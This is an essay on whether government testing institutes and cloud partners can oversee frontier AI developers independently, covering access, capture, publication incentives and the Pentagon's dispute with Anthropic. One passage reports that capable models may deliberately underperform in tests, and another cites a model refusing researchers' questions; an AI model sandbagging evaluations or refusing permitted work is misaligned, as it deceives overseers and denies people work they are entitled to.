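# Can governments and cloud partners oversee frontier AI developers independently?

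## What independent oversight requires

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bodies best placed to examine these companies often gain from their success. The British government, for instance, runs an institute that tests new models for dangers, sometimes before their public release, but it also hopes that AI companies will expand in the UK, where the AI sector was worth £5.8 billion in 2023. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the government has reason not to antagonise executives who could expand that industry or withdraw it. A cloud company that has invested in a developer has a more direct conflict of interest, since a damaging report on the developer's model may lower the value of its investment.

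A developer can test its own models and largely decides what anyone else sees of them. The two best-known government testers are AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Both can examine a model before release and report their findings, but neither can forbid the release. Cloud partners, such as Microsoft and Amazon, supply a developer's computing power and often also invest in it and sell its models. They can refuse to sell a model or, at the extreme, cut off the computers it runs on. Third-party evaluators are organisations that belong neither to a developer nor to a government. An "overseer" is any outside body that examines a developer and can report on it, restrict it or stop it.

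### Five steps from access to action

An overseer has to get access to a model, test it, judge the results, publish a finding and see that somebody acts on it. Different parties control different steps, so an institute is usually independent at some steps but not at others.

Developers almost entirely control evaluators' access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most evaluators get the same public access as ordinary users, and that developers who grant more usually do so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. AISI's access is also voluntary. An overseer that depends on a developer for access to future models may avoid disputes over current ones, and this can look like ordinary courtesy. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that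 this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime.

The overseer and the developer share control of testing. The overseer may choose the tasks, but the developer can influence the timing and scope, which lets it prepare for the tests or narrow them. The developer may also own the computers on which the tests run. If company staff could watch the tests, they might adjust the model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. AISI therefore got the companies to agree not to keep logs of its tests.

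The overseer's own staff have to judge the results, and this is where the effects of dependence are hardest to detect. Test scores are seldom enough to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release, and Irving conceded that the science of evaluation is too weak to rule out every risk. Staff must therefore decide whether a worrying but ambiguous result amounts to a warning. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer, or whose minister has just announced an investment by it, may repeatedly resolve doubtful cases in its favour without writing anything false.

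Whether an overseer can publish its findings may depend on its contract with the developer or on its political superiors. Withheld findings are the sign of such dependence, but they are hard to interpret because some secrecy is legitimate. A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, for example, would itself be dangerous. AISI often keeps its results private, citing security and intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues observed that outsiders can rarely tell from public information about a model whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The standards used to judge a model can also be secret. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it released neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

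Someone other than the tester usually decides whether to act on a finding. A developer can fix a fault or delay a launch, a government can restrict a model, and a cloud partner can stop selling it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for AISI, ruled out giving the institute any responsibility for release decisions. Oversight is not independent at this last step if the person who receives a sound finding would lose money or political standing by acting on it. This can also weaken the testing, because a tester who expects no action and fears losing access has little reason to press a disputed finding.

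### Independence in fact and in appearance

An overseer is independent in fact when it is free to reach and state an adverse finding, and independent in appearance when informed outsiders can see that it is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, sets standards for government audits that cover both. Under GAO's *Independence*, the test of appearance is what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude from the relevant facts, including any safeguards. A threat is unacceptable if it could compromise the auditor's judgement, or if it would lead such a person to conclude that it had. An audit can therefore fail on appearance alone. Appearance matters because the people who rely on a finding cannot inspect the auditor's mind and can judge only from the circumstances.

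GAO wrote these rules for auditors of public bodies. They do not bind AI institutes, but the threats to independence they list apply well to the institutes' work. These include undue reliance on income from the audited body, job negotiations with it, outside interference over appointments and pay, unreasonable time limits, and authority to overrule the content of a report. The rules also list placing the audit unit in the reporting line of the people it audits, a threat that no individual's honesty can remove.

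For an overseer of AI developers it helps to ask about five kinds of independence separately.

- Funding: nobody with a stake can cut the overseer's money because of a finding.
- Appointment: nobody with a stake can choose or remove its head to influence its findings.
- Access: it can see what it needs without the developer's consent.
- Publication: it can release a finding without permission from the developer or from a political superior.
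- Action: it can respond to a finding itself, or pass it to someone who has no stake in ignoring it.

Independent oversight requires funding, access to models and freedom to publish, and a body can have some of these without the rest. AISI had £100 million in public funding, so it did not need developers' money to run its tests, but it saw unreleased models only because developers agreed to show them. In May 2026 CAISI reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments the next month.

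Legal protections do not guarantee independence in practice either. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators, scored on factors such as terms of office, dismissal rules and budget sources, with their independence from politicians in daily practice. The relationship was weakly positive and statistically insignificant, and formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but little independence in practice, while Germany's had more in practice than on paper. The sample is small and does not show that statutes are useless, but the result suggests looking at an overseer's record as well as its charter. *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) argued that a regulator inside a ministry can even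 be more independent than one in a separate body. Gilardi and Maggetti also reported signs that older agencies have more practical independence from politicians, which may be a disadvantage for two institutes that date from 2023.

### Capture, politicisation and the dual mandate

Regulatory capture is the steering of a public overseer towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from the public's. George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits with formalising the theory, thought that industries normally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss of Harvard Business School define capture more narrowly. Their definition, as quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation bend towards the industry consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the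 industry itself". People often use the word more loosely. Carpenter and Moss recall that after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, a newspaper columnist described the US offshore oil regulator as a rubber stamp for BP. They treat such charges as perhaps quite plausible but don't call them proven.

Under the stricter definition, a government that goes easy on a frontier AI developer because it wants economic growth or a lead over China is captured only if the industry brought about that leniency, though its oversight may still be bad. The definition also requires some measure of the public interest, and in ProMarket Carpenter suggested looking for one in the statutes that Congress has passed. This helps less where the legislature has said little, and in mid-2026 no statute yet set out CAISI's duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points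 out that AI regulators can be captured without bribery. Officials who learn the technology from a company's engineers may come to share the engineers' view of what is reasonable.

Politicisation occurs when those in power steer an overseer's findings or actions for reasons other than the evidence. It can help or hurt a company. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after Burns became director of CAISI. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and had given up Anthropic equity to take the job. An auditor might fairly have asked about either employer, and a real conflict-of-interest rule would have applied to both. But the objection reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concerned Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

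A dual mandate is one body's duty both to promote an industry and to police it. It can weaken oversight even if nobody interferes, because the conflict is part of the job. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is to create conditions for economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving CAISI to another department because that mission could clash with safety testing. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government. In Britain, AISI's founding paper said its safety work was expected to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI". A reasonable defence of this arrangement is that a serious accident would set adoption back, so testing serves growth in the long run. That defence is weakest when a finding threatens a specific launch, because the cost of delay is then certain while an accident is only possible.

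### Leniency, harshness and what independence is not

The same overseer can be too soft on one company and too hard on its rival. A cloud partner with a stake in one developer can gain when that developer's competitors do badly, so it might excuse a fault in its partner's model that it would publicise in a competitor's. Governments also have political reasons to treat companies unequally. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Groups outside the industry can also press for harsher oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists universities, lawyers, media companies and others whose livelihoods AI threatens, all of whom might lobby an AI regulator.

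A single reporting line can expose an overseer to pressure from both politicians and industry. In November 2026 former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's leadership had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) feared that decisions would be political and that findings would be kept quiet to suit the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money.

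An independent overseer would reach the same finding and recommend the same response if the same test results came from a different company's model. It must be as free to report that it found no danger as to report that it found one, so hostility toward developers is a poor sign of independence. Independence is also separate from competence and legal power. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, while an academic with no ties to any company may be entirely independent but, with only public access, badly informed. AISI can state an adverse finding but has no power to enforce it, whereas a ministry that could ban a model may badly want that model to succeed.

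### The case for close ties

Overseers need expertise, confidential information and early access that developers have, which is the main argument for keeping the two close. Public products give an incomplete view of the risks. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, and may withhold details of a risk so that criminals cannot exploit them. More capable models may also deliberately underperform in tests, so their outputs alone are a poor guide to their abilities. Closer arrangements can overcome some of these problems. CAISI says that developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can measure abilities the safeguards would hide. AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

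Overseers need knowledge as well as independence. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national-security questions, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Even a fully independent private evaluator could not replace them there. *Being an Independent Regulator*, which covers regulation in general, quotes OECD findings that regulators must not give up engagement to gain independence, and that they need regular contact with industry to understand the market.

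Testing by AISI and CAISI before release identified safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. These fixes are good evidence that working closely with developers gives testers useful knowledge, and that the arrangement works for at least some findings. They are weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious conflict, because a company loses little by accepting a flaw it can repair. A finding that the model should not launch at all would strain the relationship far more.

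The argument also justifies some ties better than others. An overseer needs to see the model and question the people who built it, but it does not need shares in the company or a commission on its sales, although a cloud partner with the relevant knowledge may have both. Access does not have to depend on goodwill either. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors under controlled terms, and TIME noted that a law requiring developers to share information would reduce AISI's need to stay on friendly terms with them. Even with such a law, the overseer would rely on people who learned their skills inside the companies, where much of the deepest work on models takes place. Some closeness would therefore remain, and the OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence* describes the difficulty that regulators have to deal regularly with the same people who may try to pressure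 them.

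## Why criticism is costly for an overseer with a stake

An overseer that publicly reports a serious fault in a model can lose early access to the developer's next model or part of the value of an investment, and the official who signed the report can lose their career. The overseer bears these losses, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never learn that a warning protected them. Even a competent overseer that doesn't want to deceive anyone can therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

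### A rule for publishing

Let B be the benefit to the overseer of publishing, such as a reputation for candour, and C the cost. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover its silence, and F the penalty it would then suffer. An overseer that considers only its own interests publishes when

B + pF > C.

Suppose a cloud partner holds a $135 billion stake in a developer, about what Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth in October 2025. If publishing a fault would cut the stake's value by 2 per cent, the cost of publishing, C, is $2.7 billion. If silence has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and publishing brings no other benefit, publishing is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds $27 billion. The 2 and 10 per cent figures are illustrative. The penalty includes everything the partner would lose on exposure: fines, lawsuits, lost customers, and the fall in the stake's value that it had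 hoped to avoid.

Raising the chance of exposure to 50 per cent would reduce the necessary penalty to $5.4 billion. A second tester with the same access, or an employee who can safely report a suppressed finding, may therefore do as much as an enormous fine. An institute whose results are confidential has no shares to lose, but hardly anyone could discover what it left out, so even a severe penalty for silence would have little effect on it.

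The same rule also explains undue harshness. When a cloud company tests a model from its partner's rival, or a government is in dispute with a developer, B is high and C is low, so even a doubtful finding is worth publishing for the overseer.

Real organisations do not calculate this neatly. The engineer who finds the fault doesn't own the $135 billion stake, and some people report what they find even when they suffer greatly for it. A stake doesn't determine what an overseer will do, but a larger stake makes the overseer's honesty depend more on conscience or outside pressure.

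### Why the pressure comes mostly from one side

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) is the classic economic account of industry influence over regulators. Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that industries try to obtain. An industry may want cash, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Cash is often less attractive than control over entry, because a subsidy draws in newcomers who then share it. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

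Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why voters may not reject such favours (ProMarket, 2021). Olson held that a small group of producers organises more easily than a mass of consumers who each lose only a little. An AI overseer faces a similar imbalance. A developer will notice an adverse finding at once and can object to it, but the people put at risk by a softened finding are scattered and usually unaware of it.

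Stigler's evidence supports a milder claim than his thesis. He examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where rail journeys were longer and so trucks competed less with trains, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways evidently influenced the limits, but so did farmers and the public's interest in undamaged roads.

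A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, citing the line that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". According to Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts the broader insight in a less absolute form. Rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favour large companies. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can afford this more easily than small ones.

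### How a supervisor and a developer can collude

Stigler's theory concerns whole industries, while Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) looks more closely at the supervisor. Its model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can see more of the agent's work than the principal can. In one of Tirole's examples, voters are the principal, a government is the supervisor and a regulated firm is the agent. With frontier AI, the public is the principal, the overseer is the supervisor and the developer is the agent.

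If the principal can see every payment, the solution is to pay the supervisor a fixed salary whatever the report contains. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns everything the supervisor knows for the price of the salary.

This solution fails once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor. Tirole imagined an engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces while the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The engineer and the worker do best by understating the faults and sharing the proceeds. The engineer's reports then carry no information, and the principal would be better off without an engineer. Tirole acknowledged this is an extreme case. If the principal can observe something else that depends on quality, such as accidents after a model's release, a supervisor can still be useful.

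Secret rewards are seldom money, because a bribe leaves evidence. Tirole noted that defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Early access to the next model could reward a testing institute in the same way. Two parties who expect to deal with each other for years can come to an understanding without stating it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model of collusion to a supervisor whom the agent rewards for not looking in the first place. An institute that agreed to narrow its tests in return for a reward would have no awkward result to suppress.

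Tirole's remedies include shorter relationships, independent auditors, job rotation for civil servants, and impersonal rules that leave the supervisor little discretion. These are hard to apply to frontier AI because testers learn a developer's systems by working on them repeatedly, and test results need too much interpretation for rigid rules to work well.

A cloud partner with shares in a developer needs no secret reward to protect it, because the partner's declared income already depends on the developer's success. The partner therefore can't be an overseer on a fixed salary, but ownership also has an advantage. Tirole showed that collusion does no harm in one special case, where the outcome is purely financial and a supervisor who doesn't mind risk bears all of it. By the same logic, an investor has a strong reason to find faults that would later damage its investment, and might test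 a model more thoroughly than a disinterested official would. This logic doesn't extend to publishing the faults, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. An investor who finds a fault will often prefer to have it fixed quietly.

### Sympathy without a bargain

Regulators can also sincerely fail to see a fault because they have come to share an industry's outlook, as the law professor Kwak (2014) describes in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. Kwak identifies three channels: regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group (identity), people they regard as more successful or expert (status), and people they know socially (relationships).

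The evidence for these tendencies comes largely from psychology and economics. In a Swiss army training programme, officers trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than those of other platoons. In another experiment, people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the experimenters had assigned the label effectively at random. Kwak argues that banking regulators were exposed to all three influences before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They often moved into the industry, and few had joined an agency to protect consumers. During a bank visit in 2010, an official from the bank's usual regulator replied "No, I'm one of you" when an executive mistook the official for a member of the new consumer protection agency.

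These experiments show that people favour their own group and defer to status even when they have no reason to, but they cannot show that such feelings changed any particular banking rule. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, and in the chapter he accepts that proof will usually be impossible. A regulator who believes in light regulation can always give respectable reasons for it. The theory still matters in practice for AI, because a ban on owning shares would not stop a tester from deferring to a famous engineer who used to be a colleague.

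### What a clean report is worth

Suppressed findings also make an overseer's other reports less valuable. If 30 of 100 models have a serious fault, an overseer whose tests catch 80 per cent of faults and raise no false alarms will find 24 of the faulty models and miss 6.

If the overseer publishes every find, 76 models receive clean reports, of which 70 are sound and 6 are faulty. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious fault from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent (6 in 76). If the overseer suppresses half its finds, another 12 faulty models receive clean reports, and the chance of a fault after a clean report is about 20 per cent (18 in 88). If it suppresses them all, the chance stays at 30 per cent and the report is worthless. In general, if π is the prior chance of a fault, d the detection rate and s the share of finds suppressed,

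P(fault | clean report) = π[1 − d(1 − s)] / [1 − πd(1 − s)].

Better testing does not make up for suppressed results. If a tester detects every fault but publishes only half of them, the chance of a fault after a clean report is still about 18 per cent. The chance is the same if the tester detects only half the faults but publishes every one it finds. Spending money on better tests may therefore achieve little if an institute is not free to report the results.

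Readers seldom know how much an overseer suppresses, so they have to guess. If they suspect that it hides half the faults it finds, they will treat its clean reports as leaving a 20 per cent risk, even when it publishes everything. This suspicion harms scrupulous overseers and developers whose models are sound, which is a practical reason to care about independence in appearance. Sincere sympathy has the same effect as deliberate concealment. If friendly testers explain away half the faults they see, a clean report leaves the same 20 per cent risk, and outsiders who have only the published reports cannot tell which has happened.

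Adverse reports are still reliable in this example because the overseer never raises a false alarm. With a hostile overseer, the adverse reports become the unreliable ones. If it reported all 24 real faults but also reported faults in 10 per cent of the sound models, 7 of its 31 adverse reports would be wrong.

The example assumes that an overseer is equally likely to hide a serious fault and a minor one. In practice, it may be most tempted to hide findings that would delay a launch, since those hurt the developer most. Its clean reports would then hide more faults, and those faults would be worse than average.

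### What experts and news reports reveal

Two studies have looked for industry influence over AI policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024. Most were with people from American research bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks, and two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

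The published results cover 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management, such as withholding facts about a model, in 9. Status came up in 7, as did influence through the media. The former staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing". An overseer that relies on a developer for its facts has the same difficulty.

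The interviews only partly support the older theories. Most experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, although concern about status was common. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy.

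The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of mechanisms may have prompted some of their answers. The counts show how many interviews a mechanism came up in, not how often it occurs or how well it works. The study also dates from early 2024, when the government testing institutes were only months old, and it is more about influence over policy than over the testing of particular models.

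In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories from earlier research, press coverage and weekly discussions among seven experts, then refined it while applying it to the articles. Of these, 25 came from the experts' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two team members read each article and settled their differences by discussion.

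The study recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms, but none in 11 of the Reuters stories. The most common types involved shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing law. Ten instances concerned the "revolving door" between government and industry, and in four of those, officials held a stake in a company while in public office. These four involve the kind of conflict described in the decision rule above, but they are too few to show how common it is.

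The totals depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' own articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They agreed on a list after discussion, but their early disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. Some categories, such as "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", describe what a company says, whether or not it changes what any official does. Birhane and colleagues state that their study measures neither the extent of capture nor its causes, so their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency needs other evidence.

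Interviews record what informed people believe, and press coding records what journalists noticed and chose to report, so neither can establish what an official would have decided without the industry's influence. Both are also more likely to capture visible activity such as lobbying than a finding that an institute quietly dropped, which may never produce a news story. Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing overseers' incentives and comparing their reports, as one experiment did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

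### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because with age it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted, although scholars have repeatedly cited it as proof that the railways captured the commission.

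They also criticise inferring capture from who benefits. Large textile firms stopped opposing federal limits on cotton dust once they had met them, and one economist concluded that the firms valued the rules for keeping out newcomers. But the rules might have lasted because American laws are hard to change, or because the public liked them. Such inferences can do harm, because casual claims of capture often accompany demands to abolish an agency that reform could have improved.

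To prove capture under the strict definition that Kwak applied to American banking, a critic must show that regulation repeatedly favoured the industry at the public's expense, and that the industry intended this and brought it about. Kwak found that even suspicious cases fell short. During a lawsuit over Citibank's credit card late fees, for example, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that supported the bank's position. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won, although 25 states had backed the customer. But one could argue that sparing banks from fifty different sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, and the regulator may simply have thought the law meant this.

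Capture is even harder to judge in frontier AI. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even the public interest is in dispute. According to ProMarket, there are no agreed measures of capture and too few qualified people to apply such measures without bias. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. When the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in 2026, outsiders lost much of the evidence they would need to judge whether the decision favoured developers.

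The test protects well against careless accusations, but failing to meet it does not clear an overseer. An institute that softens a report to keep its access, without the developer asking, may fall outside the definition because the industry did nothing to cause it. Its clean reports would still be just as misleading. To detect this self-censorship, an outsider would have to compare what the testers first wrote with what the institute published.

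## Governments as customers, promoters and possible shareholders

In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5 per cent stake while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the stake would give the government a financial interest in its own release decisions. Governments also buy frontier models and promote the companies that make them, and some officials have AI investments of their own.

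### Shares in the companies

The precedent is Intel, in which the Commerce Department took a stake of about 10 per cent in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, using money that Congress had set aside to subsidise chip factories. Days earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign over past ties to China. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump then suggested the stake and the chief executive agreed.

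After the government took a stake in Intel, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly urged technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Patterson and Mallaby recounted this New York Times report in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. It is evidence that a government may promote a company it partly owns, but not that anyone relaxed a rule for Intel. Lutnick's department also houses the government's centre for testing AI models, so if the department held a similar stake in OpenAI, the same secretary would be responsible for both the investment and the tests.

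Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched the idea of a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Under the 2026 version, leading American developers would each put 5 per cent of their shares into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* valued OpenAI's 5 per cent at $42.6 billion. The White House had recently asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners.

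There is a serious case for sharing the gains from AI with the public. If AI raises the returns to capital and makes much human labour obsolete, the owners of AI companies could take most of the benefit. Patterson and Mallaby note that the richest 1 per cent of Americans already own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the bottom half own about 2.5 per cent. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that the public should get something in return for the public computing power, contracts and energy infrastructure that developers may benefit from. However, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, valued at $42.6 billion, would be worth only about $125 per American.

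The main objection is that the government would be regulating its own asset. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2 per cent, the government would lose about $850 million on paper, roughly what it spends in an hour. The money alone should hardly influence a decision about a dangerous model, but political considerations might. Trump told TIME that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion, and a president who boasts of such gains may be reluctant to cause a visible loss. If the fund paid dividends to households, voters would also have a reason to dislike strict oversight.

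scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, argues that AI differs from earlier cases of public ownership because a bank's regulator and its shareholders both want a healthy bank, whereas a good AI regulator must sometimes act against the shareholders. The contrast is overdrawn, since bank shareholders often want to take risks that regulators forbid. But stopping a developer's main product would certainly set the two roles against each other.

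Taxes could share the gains with less favouritism. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. A tax also gives the government an interest in the industry's profits, but the government gains equally from a dollar earned by any developer. Equal stakes in every developer would come close to this. A voluntary scheme might not, because the government would own part of only the companies that joined.

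Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund with little or no voting power, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. This would prevent the government from using its votes to steer a company, but a president who controls both the fund and the regulator could still care about the share price.

The proposal has not become a deal. In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, since the subsidy law behind the Intel purchase does not cover AI developers. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and an analyst at the Cato Institute told CBS News that they would examine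 the government's existing stakes in 2027. A stake could weaken oversight of a frontier developer, but nobody has yet been able to observe this effect.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government purchasing has already led to a severe penalty. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws this chronology from a later court opinion.

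Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Both sides had respectable reasons. Amodei feared that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. The Pentagon believed that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also worried that people could die if a model refused a task during a mission. As evidence for this concern, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency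 and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms.

These reasons could justify choosing another supplier. Whether they justified the designations was a matter for two courts, which ruled under different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded the powers Congress granted. The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the memorandum was based on the assumption that Anthropic retained secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later abandoned.

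Lin also compared Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was a security risk with his proposal, days earlier, to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply its technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that officials were still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, when Lin ruled.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require malicious intent, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent uses the contract allowed. It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence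 work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

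The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because a customer can reasonably worry about a product and also want to make an example of the company that sells it. The appeals court asked mainly whether the worry was reasonable, while Lin examined why the government acted. Lin's findings are the best evidence of politicisation in any of the government's ties to developers, because they rest on the government's own documents. They concern the last step of oversight, action, where the Pentagon punished a company first and gave most of its reasons afterwards.

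OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Trump's order against Anthropic. Altman had said OpenAI shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract allowed all lawful uses but cited existing laws and policies on both subjects, and let the company keep its own safeguards on the model. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

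The Pentagon could fairly say that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted its central demand. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law changed, while OpenAI relied more on the law as it stood. Even so, the difference between the contracts seems small compared with the difference in how the two companies were treated. Lin's explanation was that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government.

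A supplier that refuses a contract term can lose far more than the contract. According to Varona's summary in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026), Anthropic's petition to the appeals court warns that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The appeals ruling may also discourage candour, because the majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Other developers build restrictions into their models too, and if they expect the government to use such information against them, they have a reason to tell government testers less. That would weaken oversight at its first step, access.

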